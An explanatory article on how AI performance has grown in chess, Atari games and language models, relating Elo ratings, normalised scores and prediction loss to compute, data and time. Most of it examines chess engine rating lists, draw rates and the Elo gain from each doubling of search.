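# How AI performance has grown in chess, arcade games and language, measured against time, computing power and data

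## What exponential, linear and sublinear progress mean

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive systems the same kind of task and recording how well each does. Three domains have records good enough to show a trend. Chess programs have played against people, and later against one another, since the 1950s. In the 2010s, Atari games, written for a home console of the 1970s and 80s, became a standard test for programs that learn. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting text, and researchers track how well they predict it and how well they do on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

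Progress in all three domains has drawn on exponential growth in computing power (the number of arithmetic operations a system uses), but chess ratings have risen almost linearly, while Atari scores and the length of task that language models complete have grown exponentially. In January 2018 Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, put the growth of computing power at 60% a year over several decades, and showed alongside it a graph of chess ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) fitted exponentials to the best Atari scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) derived a doubling time of around five months for the length of task that the leading language models complete.

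### Returns and input growth

Two relations produce any such trend. Performance depends on an input, such as compute or data; call this the returns to the input. The input in turn depends on the date, because budgets grow and chips get cheaper; call this input growth. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, multiply the two to get the yearly gain, and add a separate term for better software. With compute counted in tenfold steps, the product is:

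gain per year = gain per tenfold step × tenfold steps per year

A hypothetical game program starts with a rating of 1,000 and gains 200 points each time its compute grows tenfold. The table shows its rating under three budgets.

| Year | Compute growing tenfold every 5 years | Rating | Compute growing by 1.8 units a year | Rating | Flat compute | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
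| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,200 | 10 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,400 | 19 | 1,256 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 28 | 1,289 | 1 | 1,000 |

Performance responds to compute in the same way in all three cases, but progress over time depends on how compute grows. If compute grows exponentially, performance rises by a steady 40 points a year. If it grows by a fixed amount each year, the gains shrink over time, and if it stays flat, performance doesn't improve.

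In chess, the yearly rating gain roughly equals the gain per tenfold step in compute multiplied by the number of tenfold steps per year. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 rating points per tenfold step, and compute that grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying these gives about 34 points a year, compared with the observed 37.6. The match probably overstates compute's contribution, because software improved over the same decades and a fit of ratings against compute alone includes gains from software in the effect of compute.

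Returns are log-linear when each tenfold increase in the input adds the same amount to performance. For example, a score might rise from 50 at 1 unit of compute to 60 at 10 units and 70 at 100.

In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies performance by the same factor. A score of 50 at 1 unit of compute might become 100 at 10 units and 200 at 100 units. An error rate, where lower is better, might fall from 40% to 20% and then 10%. The general formula is performance = k × C^a, where C is compute and k and a are constants. For the score, a is about 0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2.

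Progress is sublinear in an input when performance grows by a smaller proportion than the input. If performance grows as compute to the power of 0.3, doubling compute raises performance by only 23%. But if compute also grows tenfold every five years, performance doubles in that time, which is exponential growth. The same trend can therefore be sublinear in compute and exponential in time, so "sublinear" means little unless the input and the scale are specified.

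The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double, which stays the same as the quantity grows. Growth of 60% a year gives a doubling time of about 18 months. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years reaches 3,200 after ten years.

A test saturates when systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. If one model answers 98 questions out of 100 and a much better one answers 99, their scores differ by only one point. Ho and colleagues model this with an S-shaped curve, on which a system scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. On one such curve, a capability that rises by the same amount each year gives scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress sped up and then stalled, although capability rose linearly throughout. Board games also have a maximum,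 which is perfect play. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs of increasing size on Connect Four. The programs' ratings rose log-linearly until they were within about 10 points of a perfect player's, and then levelled off.

### Elo ratings and playing strength

Chess players and chess programs share a rating scale that Arpad Elo, a chess master and physics professor, devised for the United States Chess Federation. The scale converts a difference in rating into an expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. For a player who stands d points above the opponent,

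expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 100-point rating lead has an expected score of 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to 76%. At 400 points the expected score is 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the informal threshold for a "master" at 2200 and the requirement for the grandmaster title at 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014.

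Elo predictions depend only on the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a rise from 1,000 to 1,200 is not a 20% improvement. The system also relies on players having a consistent order, in which those who beat strong players also beat weak ones. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example of a game where Elo ratings would carry no information.

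The same predictions follow from another quantity, playing strength, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired contests. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe it as a lottery: each player holds as many tickets as their strength, and one random draw decides the winner. A player with ten tickets beats a player with one ticket ten times in eleven, which is the 400-point case again. For players with strengths S₁ and S₂,

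expected score = S₁ / (S₁ + S₂) = 1 / (1 + S₂/S₁)

This agrees with Elo's formula if S₂/S₁ = 10^(−d/400). Taking logarithms of both sides gives the rating R of a player of strength S:

R = 400 × log₁₀(S) + constant

Elo is therefore a logarithm of strength, and the consequence for trends takes two more lines, which Neumann and Gros set out. Suppose ratings are log-linear in compute, with a slope of b points per tenfold step, so that R = b × log₁₀(C) + constant. Equate the two expressions for R and divide by 400:

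log₁₀(S) = (b/400) × log₁₀(C) + constant, so S is proportional to C^(b/400)

When Elo has a log-linear trend in compute, strength follows a power law. Its exponent is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. The invented program above gains 200 points per tenfold increase, so its exponent is one half, and a hundred times the compute makes it ten times as strong. The chess slope of 242 points gives an exponent of 0.6, so strength is sublinear in compute. In Hex, a game in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board, Jones measured a slope of about 500 points, which gives an exponent of 1.25, so strength grew faster than compute.

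This complicates one of Thompson and colleagues' main conclusions. They note that economists usually assume a power law between inputs and output, and they present chess as a case where an exponential increase in computing power produces only a linear improvement. That is correct in Elo points, but in playing strength their own chess data follow a power law, with an exponent between 0 and 1 as in the economists' standard formula. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) concedes that the two scales make identical predictions, and defends Elo on the ground that chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI. Early adoption makes Elo familiar, but it does not show that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in skill.

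### Game scores and prediction error

Atari games come with scores of their own, but the units have nothing to do with one another. According to the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), a professional human tester averages 30.5 points on Breakout and 42,054.7 on Seaquest. Researchers therefore rescale each game so that random play is 0% and the human reference is 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual formula, which for a game where the human outscores random play is:

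human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play on Breakout earns 1.7 points, and the human baseline is 30.5. An agent that averages 145.7 has a human-normalised score of (145.7 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 500%.

The rescaling makes scores comparable across games at two points, random play and the human tester's score. How far above the human score an agent can go depends on each game's rules. Pong ends when one side has 21 points. Since random play loses by 20.7 points on average and the human tester wins by 14.6, no agent's rescaled score on Pong can exceed about 118%. Breakout allows scores many times the human one. Dorner therefore doubts that twice the score means twice the performance in any meaningful sense.

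The most basic measure of a language model's performance is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model gives the correct next token, "Paris", a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. A better model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The published figure is the average over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

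No model can predict human writing perfectly, so average loss has a floor above zero, and power laws for loss describe how far the loss is above that floor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a floor of 1.9 in its experiments. With that floor, a fall in loss from 3.9 to 2.9 halves the part that better models can still remove, from 2 to 1.

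### Training, play and better software

A system can use compute in training, when it is built, and again for each move or answer. A traditional chess program uses most of its compute during play, examining possible continuations before each move. This is the compute that grows by 38% a year in Thompson and colleagues' chess data. The usual figures for language models concern training compute, and Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models. Compute takes about seven years to grow tenfold at the chess rate and about 20 months at the language-model rate. If each tenfold increase raised performance by the same amount in both fields, performance plotted against time would therefore rise more than four times as steeply for language models.

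Training compute and compute at play can partly replace each other. Jones took Hex programs with different amounts of training and varied the search they ran before each move, from 1 position to 512. At a fixed Elo, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed at play by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at play than in training. He suggests the exchange is nearly even because search at play has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that may come up.

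Better software is the remaining source of gains. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute or data that a system needs to reach a fixed performance. If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a given loss and a new one needs 100, the gain is tenfold. Dorner applies the same idea to data. Sample efficiency is one divided by the number of frames (screen images of the game) that an agent must see in training to reach a given score. If that number falls from 200 million to 50 million, sample efficiency quadruples. Holding performance fixed avoids having to decide how much progress a doubled score represents.

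In the invented example, software that halves the compute requirement would add 60 points even on a flat budget, because it has the same effect as doubling compute. The example treats software as a plain multiplier on compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the multiplier itself can depend on compute. They trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which takes more compute. An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms improved 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer working at small scale would have gained less than 100-fold.

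## Chess ratings from the 1950s to 2026

Chess has the longest record of the three domains, although no single rating list covers all of it. Until about 2006, testers could rate a program on the human scale by having it play people. Since then, programs have been too strong for that, and their ratings have come almost entirely from games against one another.

### From beginner to world champion

The earliest ratings are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 points as a beginner's rating and dates the first program at that level to 1957. That program was probably the Bernstein program, which was also the first to play complete games. The figure of 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source for it. Another writer's diagram shows some machine above 1,000 points as early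 as 1950. AI Impacts considers none of these sources very reliable.

According to Regan, designers of the better programs had so few chances to test them against strong human players that they had to forecast where their machines would stand on the human rating scale. In the most famous match, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, but six games are far too few to show that the machine had the higher rating.

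According to AI Impacts, programs overtook the best human players in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 on the main Swedish list. Kasparov's 2851 was then the highest rating any person had reached, and Carlsen's later record of 2882 is also below Rybka's. By this measure, programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, gaining an average of 43 points a year. Counting only to Deep Blue's victory gives 40 years.

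### How testers rate programs against each other

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began its rating list in the 1980s, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* calls it the most established. Testers play long matches between programs on standard machines, then calculate ratings from the scores. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) gives the time limit as 40 moves in two hours, followed by 20 moves an hour.

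Each entry in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) is a program on a particular machine. Stockfish 9, a version of the free program that has dominated recent championships, has 3474 points on an eight-core AMD processor and 3437 on an older Intel one. Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), a program built around a neural network, has the highest rating, 3575, while the Mephisto Roma II, a chess computer with a 10 MHz chip, has 1891. By the Elo formula, the Mephisto would score about one point in 16,000 games against Lc0, so no practical match could measure the gap. Their ratings are instead linked through a chain of programs that each played opponents closer to their own level, and errors can build up along the chain.

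Volunteers founded the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) in 2005. Members own different computers, so they adjust the time limit to each computer's speed. Kryukov's *CCRL 40/15 Testing Conditions (previously 40/40)* gives the original limit as 40 moves in 40 minutes on a reference AMD chip. Testers ran a benchmark to convert this to their own machines, and a computer twice as fast would get about half the time. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* gives the current limit as 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop chip from 2013. As long as the reference chip stays the same, increases in the top rating must come mainly from better software.

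The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament, uses far more powerful machines. From Season 28 onward, according to Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, most programs get up to 512 processor threads, and those that need graphics cards, like Lc0, get eight. Each season ends with a 100-game "superfinal" between the two best programs.

Elo measures only differences in strength between players, so CCRL needed an outside reference to set the level of its ratings. In the forum thread *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, the tester Adam Hair explains that CCRL matched the average rating of 14 programs to their average on the SSDF list of November 2006. The SSDF ratings had some connection to games against people. CCRL later lowered all its ratings by 100 points.

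A program can therefore have very different ratings at the same time. Banks reports two lists for chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares, and Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one and 3829 on the other. De Billoëz (2025), in *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)*, complains that ratings also drift gradually because strong newcomers take points from the programs below them, so an old program's rating can fall although nobody has changed it. Pohl (2026), who runs his own list, calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic human ratings for today's programs don't exist.

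### A steady trend with one jump

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for sudden leaps in the SSDF record. The study takes the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, assumes a linear trend, and measures any leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. If ratings had been rising by 50 points a year, a sudden extra 200 points would count as four years. AI Impacts found no leap of ten years or more. The largest it reports, in 2008, equalled four years of progress, "in the context of otherwise very regular progress". The ratings came from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts did not check them against the original lists.

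In 2008, the SSDF moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz machine with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of its list. AI Impacts quotes an analysis from Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that separates the effects of these two changes. CCRL and another list, CEGT, also recorded huge jumps at about that time without changing their hardware, so part of the SSDF's jump must have come from the new program. The SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points bigger than theirs, which is also how much the average program on its list gained when the new machines arrived.

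At least some of the 2008 jump came from the testing schedule. Ordinary computers had been getting faster every year, but the SSDF changed its standard machine only occasionally, so several years of hardware gains reached the list at once.

The SSDF's top rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, somewhat faster than the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues measured for 1957–2019. Growth then slowed. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) announced the first program above 3600, a new version of Lc0 rated 3610 after 297 games. That was a gain of only 52 points in almost three years, or about 18 a year.

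### Stockfish from 2024 to 2026

The record since 2023 looks much healthier in the Stockfish team's own figures. The announcements of Stockfish 17, Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 each report a test against the previous full version:

| Version | Release | Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 4 |
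| 19 | by early September 2026 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the programs swapping sides. The last two steps add up to 90 points in about two years, or 45 a year, close to the SSDF's rate before 2020.

In *SF18 finally coming*, a forum thread from January 2026, Stefan Pohl says that, as he understands it, the team releases a version once its tests show a gain of 100 points over the last full release on "normalised Elo", a scale that measures a lead against the spread of results from game to game. If so, the gains will be similar in size however fast the program is improving, and the rate of improvement can be judged only from the time between releases. Version 18 took about 17 months and version 19 about seven. Two intervals are too few to establish that improvement is accelerating, but they don't suggest a slowdown.

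These 45 points a year are not directly comparable with the older line. The SSDF's long-run slope includes gains from faster computers, while a test between two versions on equal hardware measures only software gains. The team says "up to", which means the figure is its best result. Programs also tend to gain more against their own older versions than against other opponents.

The SSDF list of December 2022 allows a comparison on more neutral ground, since it has seven consecutive Stockfish versions on the same AMD machine against a mixed field:

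| Stockfish version | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSDF rating | 3474 | 3510 | 3535 | 3554 | 3574 | 3557 | 3574 |

Stockfish gained 100 points in total between early 2018 and spring 2022, or about 24 a year. Versions 12 to 15 differ by only 20 points, which is less than the individual ratings' margins of error of 27 to 42 points. It is more likely that draws kept the SSDF's games from showing Stockfish's improvement than that Stockfish had almost stopped improving.

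### Draws and unbalanced openings

The more often two programs draw, the smaller the rating difference their games can show. Suppose that they draw 92% of their games and that the better program wins all the rest. It scores 0.92/2 + 0.08, or 54%, and a score of 54% corresponds to a lead of just 28 points. In general, for a draw rate d,

largest possible lead = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

At a draw rate of 31%, the limit is 295 points. Both rates come from actual games. Chessprogramming wiki gives 31.0% for older CCRL games at a fast time limit and 37.2% at a slow one. SCCT, another rating list, reports 92% among recent programs of nearly equal strength, most of them derived from Stockfish.

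Decisive games almost disappear when players have more time to think. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and take days over a move. One contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the correspondence world championship that began in 2022. In the 2024 candidates' event, the contributor counted 136 draws and one win, which came after an inexplicable blunder.

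Testers get around this by starting games from openings that already favour one side. Each program plays the favoured side once, and the two games are scored as a pair, since a program could otherwise win just by getting the better side. If both programs win with the favoured side, the pair is level at 1–1. To win the pair, a program must win with the favoured side and at least draw with the other.

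The choice of openings also affects the size of an Elo gain. If a new version wins 32 of 100 pairs of games, loses 8 and ties 60, with each decided pair ending 1½–½, it scores 56%, a lead of 42 points. With more balanced openings, it might win 8 pairs, lose 2 and tie 90. It still wins four pairs for each one it loses, but its score is 51.5% and its lead only 10 points. The Stockfish team's 46-point gain therefore depends partly on the positions it tests from.

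Unbalanced openings produce many decisive games in the TCEC finals. Stockfish beat Lc0 by 35 wins to 18 with 47 draws in Season 27 (*Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025), and by 36 to 21 with 43 draws in Season 28 (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). In 2026 it beat a new finalist, Reckless, 59–41. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as Stockfish's twelfth title in a row. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists the losers' scores in the previous six finals, which range from 41.5 to 48 points out of 100. Across all seven finals, Stockfish's lead was between 14 and 63 Elo points. These leads don't measure how fast the field improved, since both finalists get stronger from season to season.

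### Is there a ceiling?

If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, a program good enough to hold every draw can't lose from the normal starting position. There is then a limit to how far its rating could be below a perfect player's. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues on these grounds that ratings will stop at around 4000. He offers no calculation, and much of his article is a conversation with ChatGPT. One of his readers recalls estimating a limit of 3800 around 2010, by extrapolating the rise in draws at longer time limits and higher ratings, and now leans towards 3700.

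A rating for perfect play means little unless it refers to a named rating list. Reckless already has 4101 points on one of CCRL's lists for shuffled starting positions, but that does not show it plays perfectly. It is more useful to estimate how far perfect play lies above the best current program.

University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from a seminar on chess ratings, estimates an upper limit on ratings. The notes define a "top-class" player as one that can score at least 25% against any possible opponent, including one that plays perfectly. A 25% score corresponds to a rating deficit of 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191 points. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it, so the ceiling is no higher than the 3800s on the scale the notes use. The notes call this premise plausible for games at a slow time limit, provided that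 Stockfish varies its moves a little so that an opponent can't prepare for its mistakes. Stockfish could score 25% by drawing half its games and losing the rest. Correspondence games almost never end in a win, which supports the premise, although they show only that strong programs hold draws against each other.

Direct attempts to measure perfect play have given conflicting results. The Buffalo notes extend trends in how often human players choose the move a program prefers and in how large their errors are. Complete agreement with the program corresponds to a rating above 5000, but strong programs agree with each other on the best move only about 75% of the time. Zero error corresponds to 3193 in games from the second half of 2024, well below the ratings of existing programs. The program that judged the moves played at a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, so it couldn't reliably grade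 stronger play.

The evidence for a nearby ceiling is therefore strongest for games played from the normal starting position with plenty of time. In those games, the remaining gap may be 200 points or less, and if ratings kept rising along the straight line that fits the older ones, they would close it in about five years. Unbalanced openings and short time limits leave more room for improvement, because programs still make mistakes that lose them games. Programs can also improve by getting faster, even if every game between the old and new versions ends in a draw. According to the Stockfish team, version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

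## What a doubling of computing power buys a chess program

A faster computer lets a chess program examine more positions before each move. Programmers call each position a node and measure the size of a search in nodes per move. Extra nodes help because they let the program look further ahead, but the number of nodes needed rises steeply the further it looks.

### From positions to depth

A traditional chess program starts from the current position and generates every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on, producing a branching tree of positions. One move by one side is called a ply. At a chosen depth, the program stops and scores each final position, for instance by counting the pieces. It then works back towards the start, picking the branch with the highest score at its own turns and assuming the opponent will pick the one with the lowest. It plays the first move of the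 resulting line.

Thompson and colleagues show the cost with an imaginary game that offers ten moves in every position. Looking four plies ahead leads to 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 final positions, and six plies lead to a million. With b moves in each position and a depth of d plies, the number of positions N is

N = b^d, so d = log(N) / log(b)

Search depth grows with the logarithm of computing power. With ten possible moves per position, a computer ten times as fast searches one ply deeper, and one twice as fast gains 0.3 of a ply on average.

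A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, but a program doesn't have to examine them all. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering another. If it loses its queen for nothing to the first reply it tries, it can reject that move at once, because the opponent's other replies could only make the move look worse. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never makes the program choose a worse move. With b legal moves per position and a search d plies deep, pruning reduces b^d positions to about 2 × b^(d/2) in the ideal case, where the program always tries the best moves first. For ten moves and six plies, that is 2,000 positions instead of a million. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 3.2, the square root of 10.

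A chess program's effective branching factor is the number by which its node count is multiplied for each extra ply of depth. Modern programs keep it very low by taking risks, such as skipping moves that look bad and searching unpromising lines less deeply. Don Dailey, developer of Komodo, reports in the forum thread *Elo Increase per Doubling* that each doubling of nodes gave a little more than one extra ply, so his factor was just under 2. The Stockfish developers counted nodes in searches from the starting position. To get from depth 20 to depth 30, Stockfish 9 needed 31 times as many nodes, or a factor of 1.4 per ply, while Stockfish 17 needed only ten times as many, a factor of 1.26. These depths are nominal, since the program cuts many lines short. Better pruning reduces the nodes needed for each extra ply, but at any fixed factor, depth still grows only with the logarithm of compute.

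Ratings will then be log-linear in compute if each extra ply adds the same number of Elo points.

### Belle and the 100-point rule

Ken Thompson, a Bell Labs programmer, tested the effect of computing power in the late 1970s on his chess machine, Belle, which relied more on fast search than on chess knowledge. At the 1980 world computer chess championship, Belle won a play-off against Chaos, which examined only selected moves. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* calls this win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search can make up for missing knowledge.

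In his first experiment, Ken Thompson matched two versions of Belle that were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. He played 20 games per match, at depths from three to nine plies. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of 241 Elo points. The four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version, a gap of 168. With so few games, either figure could easily be wrong by 100 points. He then ran a larger experiment in which the versions searching four to nine plies all played one another.

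The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points to its rating. At a branching factor of 5.5, searching one more ply takes about two and a half doublings, so Newborn's rule predicts a gain of roughly 250 points per ply. Belle's rating rose at that rate between four and six plies. In deeper searches it rose by less than this, and the gain per ply shrank once Belle was above 2000.

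Ken Thompson recalled in a 2005 interview that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but that he was still on its steep part and couldn't tell where. Belle searched eight full plies, and he had estimated that a program would need 12 or 13 to compete for the world title. Each extra ply took 5.5 times the work, so reaching that depth would require 900 to 5,000 times as much computing power. IBM's Deep Blue team later expected a smaller gain of 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling, according to Thompson and colleagues. Their finished machine examined 200 million positions a second.

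### Houdini 3, one doubling at a time

Later computers made it practical to play thousands of games, whereas Ken Thompson had played 20. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos played Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of the early 2010s, against itself, allowing one copy twice as many nodes per move as the other. The first six matches had about 5,000 games each, the next three about 2,000 and the last four about 1,000.

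| Nodes per move (thousands) | Elo gain | Games drawn | Wins per loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 4 to 8 | 280 | 18% | 9.9 |
| 8 to 16 | 237 | 23% | 7.8 |
| 16 to 32 | 208 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 32 to 64 | 179 | 33% | 5.8 |
| 64 to 128 | 156 | 38% | 5.2 |
| 128 to 256 | 136 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 256 to 512 | 134 | 47% | 5.4 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 115 | 51% | 4.8 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 93 | 57% | 4.1 |
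| 2,048 to 4,096 | 79 | 61% | 3.6 |
| 4,096 to 8,192 | 78 | 64% | 4.1 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 68 | 67% | 3.9 |

The first doubling of computing power added 303 points, and the eleventh added 79. The first 11 doublings added 1,920 points in total, so each would have added about 175 if returns had been log-linear.

Laskos found a simple formula that roughly fits these results. For a program that goes from N nodes per move to 2N,

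Elo gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

Since search depth is proportional to ln N at a fixed branching factor, the gain from a doubling is inversely proportional to the square of the depth. Going from 2,000 nodes to 4 million squares the node count and doubles the depth, which should cut the gain to a quarter. The formula gives 313 points at 2,000 nodes and 78 at 4 million, and Laskos measured 303 and 78.

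If gains keep shrinking in this way, they add up to a finite total even over endless doublings. Using a more careful curve, Laskos estimated that a perfect player would be rated 4810 on CCRL's slower list, 1,640 points above Houdini 3's 3170. The estimate is sensitive to the data and formula used. It was 4870 before he added the thirteenth doubling, and another forum member got about 4550 to 4600 by summing the simple formula. Uri Blass also suspected that matches between versions so close in strength inflate the total. Laskos disagreed, but neither of them ran a direct match at four times the nodes, which would have settled the question. The measurements clearly show that returns fall, but they are weak evidence for a perfect player's rating.

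Much of the fall in the later rows comes from draws. Between the seventh doubling and the thirteenth, the Elo gain halves from 136 to 68, but the stronger copy's wins per loss fall only from 4.7 to 3.9. Without the drawn games, the gains would be 268 and 234 points. Adam Hair, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, found the same pattern in another program, Gaviota. As its searches grew from 2,000 to 128,000 nodes, the gain from a doubling fell from 194 points to 124 with draws counted, but only from 265 to 245 without them. As computing power grows, fewer games have a winner, but the program with twice the compute wins almost as large a share of those games as before.

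### Stockfish and Leela

By the 2010s, forum users were quoting 70 rating points per doubling instead of 100, and the Chessprogramming wiki equates the 50 to 60 points that Houdini 6 gained in 2017 with roughly one doubling. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) reports a much smaller effect for Stockfish 8 when searches are large. Hippke started with a search of 17.5 million nodes per move, where the program was rated 3302, and halved it 12 times. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, the next three by 20, 28 and 35, and the last, from 8,500 nodes to 4,300, by 335.

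The 14-point figure comes from only 100 games. If 80 of them were draws, its margin of error would be about 30 points either way. Hippke's sample command doesn't include a set of opening positions, so the games may all have started from the normal position, where strong programs mostly draw.

The Stockfish developers measured a much larger gain in 1,000 games from varied openings. They gave one copy of the program a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the other eight times as long. The copy with more time gained 218 points, or 73 per doubling. If their machine searched about a million positions a second, the comparable range in Hippke's results is 1.1 to 8.7 million nodes, where three doublings added only 83 points in total.

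More recent tests by the developers show how much the gain depends on the conditions. They played Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17, first with equal time and then with up to eight times as much for the older version. Each match had about 72,000 games, so chance has little effect on the results. The table shows how many points version 14 gained per doubling of its time, averaged over three doublings.

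| Starting time per game | Openings that favour one side | More balanced openings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 61 | 41 |
| 60 seconds | 39 | 21 |

The same program gained between 21 and 61 points from a doubling of computing power, depending on the time limit and the choice of openings, so a single figure for the gain means little unless both conditions are stated.

In very small searches, the gain from each doubling can rise before it falls. Blass, in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, cites a gain of only 40 points when Stockfish went from 100 nodes to 200. Going from 3,125 nodes to 6,250 added 286 points, and so did the next doubling. Going from 51 million to 102 million added only about 28, although 86 of the 100 games in that match were draws. A search of 100 nodes is probably so shallow that 100 more barely change what the program finds, because one move by each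 side at the start of a game already leads to 400 positions.

Kominek (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, drew this S-shaped curve for five versions of Stockfish. He gave each a fixed number of nodes per move and looked for the doubling that helped it most:

| Stockfish version | 1.31 | 2.11 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Elo gain from one doubling | 100 | 119 | 150 | 229 | 319 |

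Stockfish 16 gained the most from a doubling of computing power when its searches were very small. Dailey's figures for Komodo in *Elo Increase per Doubling* suggest why newer programs gain so much from doublings at that level. With four times the nodes, Komodo's average depth rose from 3.18 plies to 5.37 and its rating rose by 433 points. It gained about 200 points per ply, no more than Belle did at similar depths, but it needed less than one doubling to search a ply deeper, while Belle needed about two and a half.

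Newer versions gain less than older ones in larger searches. At five seconds per game, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth about 38 points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. Kominek attributes the flattening to the length of a chess game. Once two programs make only about one mistake in every thousand moves, most games end in a draw because neither program has made a mistake. Games lasting a million moves would allow many more levels of skill. All five curves seem to approach a limit near 4000 on his scale, which he matched to CCRL's ratings.

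Leela's (Lc0's) curve also flattens at the top, but after far fewer nodes. Its neural network both evaluates positions and selects which moves to examine. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* draws on more than 110,000 games with several programs and ties its rating scale to the SSDF's. With a single node per move, and so without looking ahead, Leela was already above 2200, because training had given the network most of that skill. At 100 nodes it was at about 3000, a gain of roughly 120 points per doubling, and beyond 10,000 nodes the curve became nearly flat.

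Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes for one early Leela network. Other users doubted that such a strong limit was real, since Leela was playing badly in TCEC with twice as many nodes. Leela can also take a thousand times as long as Stockfish to search each node, so although the gains per doubling are comparable between the two programs, the node counts at which their curves flatten are not.

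### Sixty years of programs on one line

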